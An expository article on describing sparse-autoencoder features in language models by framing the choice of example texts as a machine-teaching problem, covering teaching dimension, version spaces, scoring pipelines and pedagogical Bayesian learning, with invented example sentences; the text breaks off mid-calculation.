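# Teaching where a network feature fires with a few well-chosen examples

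## Explaining a network feature as a teaching problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network, usually a language model, compute. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers at each layer and uses them to predict the next word. Researchers want to describe in plain words what some of those numbers track. The common method is to collect texts on which a part of the network responds, show a handful to a person or a second language model, and ask what they have in common. Whoever writes the description sees only that handful, so the description depends heavily on which texts are chosen. Machine teaching, a field with roots in learning theory, studies how a teacher should choose examples so that a given learner arrives at a concept and its exact boundary.

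### What a feature is

Many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs, so a single neuron is often not the best part of a network to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that each concept has its own weighted combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the space of the neurons' activations. The word *feature* can mean either a single unit of a network or a direction of this kind.

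A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent another network's activations using a few active features out of many thousands. It takes the activation vector $x$ from one layer and computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned weights and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. It then reconstructs $x$ as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so on any one input nearly all the entries of $f$ are exactly zero. Each entry is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation on that input. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that SAEs usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are usually non-zero. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets users search 50 million features and similar vectors.

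A feature has an activation on every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The feature *fires* on a text if its activation on at least one token is above a chosen threshold. Such a text is an activating example, and any other text is a non-activating example. The choice of threshold can change which concept the feature seems to represent. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. A threshold near zero therefore includes a good deal of unrelated text, while a threshold of 5 picks out almost only Arabic script. The feature also misses some Arabic script, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fires instead.

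Turning a graded activation into a yes or a no loses information. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that the loss is small for SAE features. A feature is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor could capture most of the variation by outputting the feature's average non-zero value when it predicts that the feature fires, and zero otherwise.

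### From activations to a description

The automated method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described GPT-2 neurons and then predicted their activations from those descriptions. Paulo and colleagues built an open version for SAE features. Like most such pipelines, it collects activations, generates explanations, and scores them.

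The pipeline runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature fires. Some features rarely fire. In one large SAE, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired on this sample, so there were no examples to show for them.

The *explainer* is the person or language model that sees examples and forms a description. In this pipeline it is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, which receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and returns a short description. In each example, marks surround the tokens on which the feature fires, and the strength of each activation follows the text. Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 per million features.

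Other pipelines differ mainly in how they pick examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. MaxAct\*, a baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025), stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 inputs from them at random. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* uses the simplest rule, giving the model only the strongest examples, each cut to 24 tokens around the peak. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of rule changes the resulting descriptions.

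Human explainers usually work from a dashboard. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes one that shows the texts with the highest activations, the output words that the feature makes more or less likely, some statistics, often a machine-written description, and a box where anyone can enter text to see how strongly the feature fires on it. The strongest examples are displayed most prominently. Bricken and colleagues had reason to distrust these examples, because many neurons that seem to have a single meaning in their top examples turn out to have several at lower activations. For their own human ratings, they divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each.

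### An invented feature

Our example is an invented feature that fires on the word "return" when the text is about finance. The texts and activations in the table are also invented. There are many real features like this. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on "the" in mathematical prose, and in one of their SAEs over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

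| Invented text | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| The company will return cash to shareholders this year | 9.1 |
| Investors expect the fund to return 8 per cent | 8.7 |
| The bank promised to return capital to bondholders | 8.4 |
| The return on savings accounts barely moved | 2.3 |
| They return to the village every summer | 0 |
| The bank raised its dividend in March | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the top four texts are activating examples. If the explainer sees only the three strongest, "the word *return* in financial text", "the word *return*", "any financial text" and "verbs of going back" all fit. The last resembles the explainer's description of a real, unrelated feature that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate their pipeline. That feature fires on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement.

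Every text on which the invented feature fires contains the word "return" and is about finance, so no activating example, strong or weak, can rule out "the word *return*" or "any financial text". The sentence about the village rules out the first explanation, and the sentence about the dividend rules out the second, because the feature fires on neither sentence. The savings-account text, on which the feature does fire, rules out "verbs of going back" because it uses "return" as a noun. But its activation is low, so a rule that keeps only the strongest examples would drop it.

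Kim and colleagues call the mistake of settling on "the word *return*" *Missed Context*, meaning that the explanation leaves out a topic, domain or tone that the activating examples share. EleutherAI, a research group whose 2024 post describes an early version of the Paulo pipeline, gives a similar example of a real feature, which fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers many texts where the feature doesn't fire, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't".

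### Testing the description

A *scorer* is a model that uses a description to predict whether the feature fires on new inputs. Paulo and colleagues rely mostly on two tests.

In *detection scoring*, the scorer gets the description and a mix of whole texts, some of which activate the feature, and judges whether each text does. The score is the share of texts it judges correctly.

In *fuzzing scoring*, the scorer reads texts with some words marked and judges for each text whether the feature fires on the marked words. Some texts have the wrong words marked on purpose. The score is again the share of correct answers.

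EleutherAI's detection set-up used 50 activating texts (five from each tenth of the activation distribution) and 20 random non-activating ones. Its fuzzing set-up used 70 activating texts, 20 of them with the marks in the wrong place.

The two tests catch different errors. The description "any financial text" should do badly at fuzzing, because it gives a scorer no reason to prefer a mark on "return" to a mark on "shareholders". The description "the word *return*" would pass fuzzing without a mistake. It would probably pass detection too, because few random texts contain the word at all. Paulo and colleagues note that, in their own method, random non-activating texts cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context. The scores do differ when the word is common and context decides which texts count. One feature in their study had a description, roughly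 "verbs that link a subject to additional information", that scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right word once it was marked, but could not reliably tell which texts the feature fires on.

### The same problem as teaching

This can be restated in terms of machine teaching. The target concept is the set of inputs on which the feature's activation exceeds the threshold. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) comes close to this definition when it treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that refer to some concept. The teacher is the person or program that picks the examples, and it can label any text without error because it can run the network. The learner is the explainer. Paulo and colleagues do not describe their pipeline this way, and they select examples without predicting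 what the explainer will conclude. The nearest formal relative in interpretability is probably *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which treats the search for a neuron's concept as machine learning run in reverse, roughly in the sense that the neuron stays fixed and the search is over concepts.

What teaching adds is easiest to see in an example from Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. Numbers between 0 and 1 carry the label "yes" if they reach some cut-off and "no" if they fall short, and a learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001. A passive learner receives numbers at random with their labels and needs on the order of a thousand of them, since it can place the cut-off only somewhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". An active learner chooses which numbers to ask about. It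 can halve the remaining range with each question, and about ten questions will do. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, however fine the precision. (The smallest number of examples that pins down a concept exactly is its teaching dimension.)

Passive learning is close to hopeless for features. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature, so a learner given a thousand random texts would most likely see none on which the feature fires. Active learning is workable. A person who types sentences into Neuronpedia's test box is an active learner, and so is the agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which probes a feature with short texts and revises its description after feedback. But an active learner has to think of the right text to try, and someone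 convinced that the feature tracks "the word *return*" may never try a sentence about a village. The teacher has an advantage because it has already run the network over the whole collection and can search it for pairs of similar texts of which only one activates the feature, though this search takes some effort.

A teacher usually has the concept in mind, as a geologist does when choosing rock samples for students. Zhu and colleagues also allow for a teacher who has full information about the target but no compact way to state it. Their example is a person who can point to the passages they want from web pages but cannot write the rule that would extract them. A program with access to a feature is in that position, because it can get the feature's activations on any text even when nobody can yet say what the feature responds to. The program can't check the learner's description by reading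 it, so a scorer compares the predictions that follow from the description with the activations. Zhu and colleagues also separate teachers who may construct any example from those who must choose from a pool of real items. Most explanation pipelines are of the second kind, since they draw on a fixed collection of text.

Treating explanation as a teaching problem covers only when a feature fires, and leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but that has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Liu and colleagues studied features for which they had reliable descriptions of both the activating inputs and the effect on output, and in 70.7% of them the two descriptions did not match in meaning.

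Zhu and colleagues' two examples are enough only because the learner already knows that the concept is a cut-off. If it also considered concepts such as "between 0.3 and 0.4", a "no" just below 0.3 and a "yes" just above would not show where the interval ends, and the teacher would need another pair. The set of concepts a learner can consider is its *hypothesis class*. Zhu and colleagues can write the cut-off learner's class in one line, but the class for a language model that reads three sentences about returning money contains every description the model might produce, and nobody has a list of those.

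## How few labelled examples fix a boundary

The exact counts in teaching theory come from small artificial classes where every hypothesis can be listed, which isn't possible with a language model. These counts are still relevant to network features because they show what makes one example more informative than another and why some claims about a feature take very many examples to teach. Most of the counts come from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992).

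### Version spaces and teaching sets

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs. A concept $c$ gives each input the label 1 or 0, and it *covers* the inputs that it labels 1. A hypothesis class $C$ is a set of concepts, one of which is the target $c^*$. The teacher shows a set $D$ of labelled examples $(x, y)$ with $y = c^*(x)$. The concepts that agree with every label in $D$ form the *version space*:

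$$VS(D) = \{\, c \in C : c(x) = y \ \text{ for every } (x,y) \in D \,\}$$

A version-space learner keeps this whole set and has no favourite within it. $D$ is a teaching set for $c^*$ when $VS(D) = \{c^*\}$. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and for a class it is the largest such size over the concepts in it:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{D \,:\, VS(D) = \{c\}} |D|$$

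Because of the maximum, one awkward concept can set the figure for a whole class.

Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every learner that outputs a hypothesis consistent with the examples. Otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code beforehand, with the tenth input standing for the tenth concept, and a single example would identify any concept. The requirement rules out such codes, but it also prevents the teacher from exploiting how a particular learner chooses among consistent hypotheses.

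In a finite class $C$, $|C| - 1$ examples are always enough to identify the target concept, because each other concept differs from it on at least one input, and showing that input with its label rules the other concept out. The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of labels an active learner must request in the worst case, since the labelled examples that let it identify a concept form a teaching set for that concept.

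### A threshold on a line

For the earlier example of a cut-off between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues also give general error rates. After $n$ random examples the error is roughly $1/n$, the typical gap between neighbouring points, and after $n$ questions it is roughly $1/2^n$. If the teacher gives a "no" and a "yes" at a distance $\epsilon$ on either side of the cut-off, the error is at most $\epsilon$, which the teacher can make as small as they like.

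If the cut-off can be any real number, no finite number of examples teaches it exactly. There is always an interval between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and every cut-off in it fits the examples. The teaching dimension is therefore infinite, as Liu and Zhu (2015) point out in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*. Two examples are enough when the inputs and cut-offs are whole numbers. In Liu and Zhu's example, the inputs are the integers 1 to 10 and the possible cut-offs are 1 to 11. To teach a cut-off of 9, the teacher shows that 8 is a "no" and 9 is a "yes". The two extreme cut-offs need only one example each.

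A feature also fires when a value, its activation, passes a threshold, but the two texts closest to that threshold on either side may teach an explainer little about where the feature fires. A program could find the pair by sorting a collection of texts by activation, but the explainer reads the texts and cannot see the activation scale on which they are close. Suppose the invented "return" feature has a threshold of 1, with an activation of 1.1 on a recipe and 0.9 on a football report. The explainer would learn almost nothing about the word "return" or about finance from this pair.

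Such pairs may well be common. Most of the tokens that barely activate Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature are not Arabic, so texts near a low threshold can be the least typical ones. There may also be no near miss in activation, because an SAE feature is exactly zero on almost every input. The sentence about returning to the village and a Korean poem both have an activation of zero. A useful pair therefore has to be close in properties the explainer can see.

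### Conjunctions

Suppose the explainer describes each text by $n$ yes-or-no properties and considers only *conjunctions*, which are lists of requirements that a text must meet all at once. A conjunction can require a property to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are $3^n$ of them. The target makes requirements of $r$ properties (the relevant ones) and ignores the rest. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is

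$$\min(r + 2,\; n + 1).$$

The teaching set begins with two activating examples that agree on every relevant property and disagree on every irrelevant one. Because each irrelevant property is present in one example and absent in the other, no conjunction consistent with both can require its presence or absence. This leaves the $2^r$ conjunctions built from subsets of the $r$ values that the two examples share.

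The teacher then adds $r$ non-activating examples, each a copy of an activating example with one relevant property flipped. Any remaining conjunction that omits that property would cover the copy, so the non-activating label rules it out. After all $r$ copies, only the target remains.

When at least one property is irrelevant, the teacher needs at least two activating examples and $r$ non-activating ones. With a single activating example, the learner could still infer a conjunction that requires all $n$ of that example's values. That conjunction accepts only that example, so it is consistent with any non-activating examples. With only $r - 1$ non-activating examples, one can pick a relevant property that each of them fails and build a conjunction from just those properties. It rejects every non-activating example and accepts every activating one, but it has at most $r - 1$ requirements and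 so is not the target. If all $n$ properties are relevant, one activating example is enough because there is no irrelevant property to vary, and the total is $n + 1$.

If the learner never considers that a concept might require a property to be absent, the number of examples needed drops to $\min(r + 1, n)$. A single activating example that has only the relevant properties then shows that no other property is required. Goldman and Kearns give a similar construction for properties that come in degrees. When the concept is a box in $d$ dimensions on a grid, the teacher shows two opposite corners of the box and one point just outside each of its $2d$ faces. This takes $2d + 2$ examples however fine the grid is.

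These numbers are small compared with what other learners need. With six properties, seven taught examples identify any conjunction exactly, according to *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011). The standard bound requires 96 random examples to be 95% sure of a hypothesis with at most 10% error. An active learner needs at least ten questions and may need up to 64, which is every possible input.

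### The "return" feature in four examples

This example uses five properties of a text: whether it contains the word "return", is about finance, contains a number, is a question, and is about the future. The invented feature depends on the first two, so $n = 5$, $r = 2$ and the teacher needs four examples. The texts are also invented.

| Text | "return" | Finance | Number | Question | Future | Fires |
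|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the fund return 8 per cent to investors? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bondholders demand a return on their capital. | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Will the fund pay 8 per cent to investors? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Will the storks return in 8 weeks? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

There are 243 conjunctions to begin with. The question about the fund's return leaves 32, and the sentence about bondholders leaves four: "any text", "any text with the word *return*", "any financial text" and "the word *return* in financial text". The question about what the fund will pay removes "any text" and "any financial text". The example about storks removes "any text with the word *return*", leaving only the target, "the word *return* in financial text".

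The same arithmetic shows how little a carelessly chosen non-activating example can rule out. Suppose the explainer has seen only the question about the fund's return and has 32 conjunctions left. A non-activating text that differs from it in just one property removes 16 of them, because half of the 32 ignore that property. A non-activating text that differs in all five removes only the conjunction that covers every text. In general, a text that differs in $k$ of the $n$ properties removes $2^{n-k}$ conjunctions. A random passage of web text is unlikely to share many properties with a sentence about an investment fund, so it usually removes few conjunctions.

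Four examples are enough only if the learner considers just these five properties. Both activating texts in the table also mention people who are owed money, so an explainer could conclude that the feature fires on "return" in financial text that mentions investors or lenders, and the table doesn't rule this out. Replacing the example about bondholders with the earlier sentence "The return on savings accounts barely moved" removes the coincidence without adding an example. The count of $r + 2$ doesn't depend on $n$ once there is at least one irrelevant property, so further irrelevant properties require no more examples as long as the activating examples differ in them.

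With real texts that condition gets harder to meet as $n$ grows, since no two sentences differ in every irrelevant respect. More activating examples make up for this, up to a point. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant properties and each is present in half of the activating texts, independently of the others. Two random activating texts will agree on about 500 of them, ten will all agree on about two, and twenty will almost certainly agree on none. But if a property is present in 95% of activating texts, 40 random ones have about a one in eight chance of all having it, so the teacher has to look for an activating text without it.

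### What activating examples cannot do

Suppose the class contains a hypothesis $h$ that is broader than the target $c^*$, meaning that $h$ covers every input the target covers and at least one more. If the teacher shows only activating examples, then $c^*(x) = 1$ for each of them, and so $h(x) = 1$ too. This means $h$ agrees with every label and stays in the version space, even if the teacher shows every activating text in existence. A concept therefore has a teaching set made only of activating examples if, and only if, no broader concept is in the class.

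For a version-space learner, activating examples can only remove hypotheses that are too narrow, so a display of top activations is no evidence against "any financial text" or "any text". The strongest activating examples may be a poor choice even for removing narrow hypotheses, if they resemble one another in ways unrelated to the feature. By the same proof in reverse, non-activating examples alone never remove a hypothesis narrower than the true one, including the hypothesis that the feature never fires.

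People and language models reach narrow descriptions from activating examples alone, so they are not version-space learners. They prefer some hypotheses to others even when all of them fit the labels. The labels can't determine whether the preferred hypothesis is right.

Token marks weaken the result a little. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues shows the explainer which tokens the feature fires on, so every unmarked word in an activating text is a token-level non-activating example. An unmarked "shareholders" is evidence against the explanation "any word in a financial text". But the marks don't rule out "the word *return*", because every "return" in a financial text is marked. Ruling it out would require an unmarked "return", which is unlikely to appear in an activating text.

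Even a cooperating teacher and learner can need many examples. In *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025), the two agree on one example set per concept, chosen so that for any two concepts, at least one is inconsistent with the other's set. When the concepts are arcs on a ring of points, two labelled examples are always enough if the teacher may use negatives. With positives only, no fixed number is enough for rings of every size.

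### The cost of "fires nowhere else"

Non-activating examples are necessary, but a few of them aren't always enough. Suppose a class over $n$ inputs contains the empty concept, which covers no inputs, and every *singleton*, a concept that covers exactly one. The teacher can identify any singleton with one example, the input it covers. Identifying the empty concept takes all $n$ examples, because if the teacher leaves out an input $x$, the singleton that covers only $x$ is still consistent with the rest. Lee, Servedio and Wan use this class in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* to show that a concept class can be easy to learn and hard to teach.

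The empty concept is a plausible description of a feature. Some SAE features never fired on the text that Paulo and colleagues collected. The learner can't tell whether one of those features is dead or would fire on a phrase missing from the sample, no matter how many texts it sees on which the feature doesn't fire.

Features that do fire raise the same difficulty. Suppose that, for each text outside the target, the learner also considers the hypothesis "the target, and also this one text". Each of these rivals disagrees with the target on a single input, so the teacher must show every non-activating text to rule them all out. Teaching "the feature fires on *return* in financial text" takes few examples when the alternatives are other conjunctions. Teaching "and nowhere else" takes a huge number if the learner takes arbitrary exceptions seriously. The learner has some reason to do so, because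 many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs.

A much more restricted class than this can still require many examples. Suppose the explainer considers rules made of one conjunction or two joined by "or", as it would have to for a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The target is still "the word *return* in financial text", with the same five properties. The target covers 8 of the 32 combinations of those properties. For each of the other 24, the class contains a rival rule, "*return* in financial text, or exactly this combination". The teacher must show all 24 to rule these out, where two non-activating examples were enough before. With 20 properties, the number is 786,432.

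The number of examples needed depends on whether the learner knows how many conjunctions to expect. Goldman and Kearns show that if the learner knows there are $k$, and no conjunction requires anything to be absent, the teacher can teach them one at a time. The number of examples is then at most $k$ plus the total number of requirements. The "stop" feature has two conjunctions with two requirements each, so six examples are enough. Four will do if each non-activating example serves both conjunctions. One of these texts has "stop" and neither of the other words, and the other has "don't" and "won't" but no "stop". Goldman and Kearns observe that a teacher can force the learner to add another conjunction but cannot limit the number. A prompt that asks an explainer for the single pattern behind a set of texts limits it to one, which is wrong if the feature is really a mixture.

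Even if a feature only requires properties to be present, never absent, the number of examples needed to teach it can still grow exponentially. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for a feature that fires when any of several conjunctions holds, taught to a learner that allows for one more conjunction than the feature has. For example, if 20 properties are split into four groups of five and the feature fires whenever all five properties in any group are present, the teacher must show at least 625 non-activating examples. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that the teaching dimension is exponential for a wider class, short formulas built from "and" and "or" without negation. This result answered a question Goldman and Kearns had left open.

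Several theorists have concluded that the maximum in the definition of teaching dimension is the wrong measure. Goldman and Kearns prove that when a class has the largest possible teaching dimension, $|C| - 1$, removing one concept reduces it to 1. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes a less demanding model, in which the teacher teaches the easiest concepts, removes them from the class and repeats the process on the rest. Lee and colleagues average over the class instead. For the singletons and the empty concept, the average is just under two. For concepts with at most $s$ conjunctions over $n$ properties, they prove an average of order $ns$, because most such concepts use all $s$ conjunctions and have none left to cover an exception.

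A low average number of labelled examples per concept is of little use to someone explaining a feature. When a class contains the target and variants that each add one text to it, the target is always the hard concept to teach. The variants are easy to teach and lower the average, but they are the mistaken descriptions of the feature.

A more promising option is a variant that Goldman and Kearns suggest, in which the teacher has to rule out only the hypotheses that are wrong on more than a small share of inputs. A description that errs on one text in a billion would then count as learned, and "fires nowhere else" would become "fires almost nowhere else". Random examples are good at teaching such approximate claims. The number needed depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For the class of singletons and the empty concept,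 the VC dimension is 1, while the teaching dimension is $n$. Goldman and Kearns show that for other classes the VC dimension can be the larger of the two.

The general relationship between teaching and the VC dimension is still partly open. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) states one of the best-known questions, whether every finite class of VC dimension $d$ has at least one concept with a teaching set of size proportional to $d$. For $d = 1$ the answer is yes, and one example is enough.

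### Finding the smallest teaching set

Goldman and Kearns prove that finding a smallest teaching set is the same problem as *set cover*. In set cover, the task is to pick as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every object in a collection. Here the objects are the $|C| - 1$ rival hypotheses, and each input gives the set of rivals that it rules out.

Suppose the rival descriptions for the texts in the earlier table are "the word *return*", "any financial text" and "verbs of going back". The dividend sentence rules out "any financial text", and the village sentence rules out the other two. No single text rules out all three. So for a learner that considers only the correct description and these three rivals, the smallest teaching set has two examples, and the feature fires on neither. The savings-account sentence is redundant because the other two sentences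 already rule out every rival.

Set cover is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Goldman and Kearns note that it remains NP-hard when each input is a positive example of at most three concepts. These results apply when the class is given as an explicit list, and Goldman and Kearns left open whether optimal teaching is also hard for natural classes with a compact description. Servedio showed that for intersections of two halfspaces, even computing the length of the shortest teaching sequence is hard. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The activation vectors on which an SAE feature fires form a halfspace, and those on which two features fire together form an intersection of two.

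This hardness is probably not the obstacle to teaching features. A greedy rule that repeatedly picks the input that rules out the most remaining rivals gives a set of examples within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible set. With fifty rival descriptions and a few thousand candidate texts, this takes little computation. The difficulty is in listing the rivals, because the chosen examples may fail to rule out one that nobody listed.

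### Learners that fit a model, and learners that slip

Most machine-learning systems fit a single model by optimisation instead of keeping a version space, which changes how many examples they need. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. On the real line, it picks the midpoint between the closest "no" and "yes", so two examples can teach it an exact cut-off, which a version-space learner could never reach. Liu and Zhu show that two examples can also teach an SVM a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, provided the boundary crosses the line segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

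A closer pair of examples is always better for a version-space learner, but Liu and Zhu's conditions imply that their two points for teaching an SVM must lie at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the SVM's penalty on large weights. The teacher may also have to give false labels. Ridge regression, which fits a line while shrinking its slope towards zero, learns the right slope from one example only if the teacher exaggerates the label to offset the shrinkage.

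In principle, then, two activation vectors could teach an SVM the whole boundary of an SAE feature. The teacher would have to construct those vectors, since a collection of real texts is unlikely to contain a suitable pair, and Liu and Zhu do not cover the case where the teacher must choose from a fixed pool. Teaching the SVM also would not produce a description of the feature. An explainer that reads words is a different learner, and nobody has written down the objective it optimises.

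The counts above assume that the learner never makes a mistake when it checks a hypothesis against an example, but learners do make mistakes. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) drop that assumption in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. A learner that discards hypotheses as soon as they conflict with an example is especially fragile, because one mistake can discard the right hypothesis for good. In their example, a teacher wants to convey "numbers ending in 7" and shows 27 as a positive example, partly to rule out "prime numbers". A learner with a 10% chance of taking 27 for a prime will sometimes keep the wrong hypothesis. Showing 13 as a negative example would be safer, since few learners are unsure whether 13 is prime.

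They tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with five hypotheses: multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. For each number up to 1,000 and each divisor, they asked the model 20 times whether the number was a multiple of the divisor, which gave an error rate for every check. Then they showed it one number at a time, each a multiple of only one of the five divisors, and asked 100 times per number which divisor it was. When they chose numbers on which the model's checks were reliable, its error rate was always below 10% and often zero. Numbers chosen without regard to reliability could produce error rates above 50%, and in some cases 100%. With teaching sets of two numbers, one positive example and one negative, errors were more frequent and depended less on the reliability of the checks.

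The experiment is small, and it deliberately uses a weak model because stronger ones hardly ever get these divisions wrong. But whether a text "is about finance" is a vaguer question than whether 7 divides 735, and even a strong model may well answer it inconsistently. This suggests that each non-activating example for a feature should unmistakably lack one relevant property, as the storks do. A sentence about returning a library book to avoid a fine would be a worse choice, because an explainer could reasonably take it to be about money.

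A teaching set can't guarantee that a fallible learner will identify the target concept, so Telle and colleagues loosen the requirement. The learner must, with probability at least $p$, end up with a concept that agrees with the target on at least a share $q$ of inputs. They also distinguish a learner who only has to name the concept, which someone else then applies without error, from a learner who must also apply it and will make further mistakes. Automated interpretability falls between the two, because the explainer names the concept and a separate scorer applies it, making mistakes of its own.

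## What a learner infers when examples were chosen to help it

A version-space learner can never reject a description that is too broad using activating examples alone, but people often do. Someone who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians will probably take it to mean Dalmatians, not dogs, because three random dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians, and because a person teaching the word "dog" would have shown some variety. The first reason assumes the examples were drawn at random, and the second assumes a teacher chose them to help. Either assumption lets the learner manage with fewer examples if it is true, but can make the learner confident of the wrong concept if it is false.

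### Random examples and the size principle

A Bayesian learner holds a degree of belief in each hypothesis $h$ and revises it after seeing examples $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the learner's belief in $h$ before seeing the examples, and $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing exactly these examples if $h$ is the target, which depends on how the examples are supplied. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes two random processes for supplying them, following earlier work by Joshua Tenenbaum and Griffiths.

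In *weak sampling*, someone picks inputs from the whole collection and then labels them. The choice doesn't depend on the target, so the examples are equally probable under every hypothesis that agrees with the labels. The learner drops the inconsistent hypotheses and keeps its earlier preferences among the rest.

In *strong sampling*, someone picks examples at random from the members of the concept. If a concept $h$ has $|h|$ members, each one has probability $1/|h|$, so $n$ independent picks have probability $(1/|h|)^n$ if $h$ contains all of them and zero otherwise. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger concept therefore raises the probability of the smaller one relative to the larger, which is called the *size principle*.

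Suppose a tenth of the texts containing the word "return" are financial. One activating text picked at random then favours the description "'return' in financial text" over the broader "the word 'return'" by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. The broad description stays in the version space, but few learners would still believe it. Word learning seems to work this way. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum in which children and adults extended a new word more widely after one labelled example than after three.

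### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Examples chosen by a good teacher work better than a random sample. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) gives the example of teaching "even numbers" with either 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both sets are equally likely to be drawn at random from a finite list of even numbers if repeats are allowed. But a learner who sees three 2s will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

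Shafto and Goodman's model of *pedagogical sampling* describes the teacher and the learner with a pair of equations:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the target. The learner applies Bayes' rule, but the likelihood is now the probability that a helpful teacher would have picked these examples.

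The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the target. At $\alpha = 1$ the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief in the target that it would produce, and as $\alpha$ grows further the teacher increasingly gives only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout. They argue that always giving the best example works only if the teacher knows exactly which hypotheses the learner is considering, and that a softer preference works better when the teacher is slightly wrong about the learner.

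Each equation refers to the other, so a solution has to satisfy both at once. One way to find one is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would believe, work out what a teacher would then pick, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting distribution determines which one this procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when negative examples are possible and from strong sampling when they are not. They claim only that people's choices match the stable result, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

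### How one positive example can mark the outer edge

Suppose that the only texts in the world are three from the earlier table: (a) the company returning cash to shareholders, (b) the return on savings accounts, and (c) the people returning to the village. The learner considers three descriptions of the feature, each broader than the one before:

- "*return* in text about paying investors" covers {a}
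- "*return* in financial text" covers {a, b}
- "the word *return*" covers {a, b, c}

The learner finds the three equally likely at first. The teacher then shows text b and says that the feature fires on it.

A learner starts with three equally likely concepts, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and is shown the example b. If it only checks consistency, it rules out {a} and gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. Under the size principle, it also assumes the example was drawn at random from the concept. The example b then has probability 1/2 if the concept is {a, b} and 1/3 if it is {a, b, c}, so the learner's belief in {a, b} rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

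Now suppose that the learner assumes a helpful teacher with $\alpha = 1$, who in turn assumes a learner that only checks consistency. A teacher who wants to convey {a, b} can show a, which would produce a belief of 1/3 in the target, or b, which would produce 1/2. This teacher shows b with probability (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 3/5. A teacher who wants to convey {a, b, c} can also show c, which would make the learner certain, and so shows b with probability (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 3/11. The learner's belief in {a, b} after seeing b is therefore

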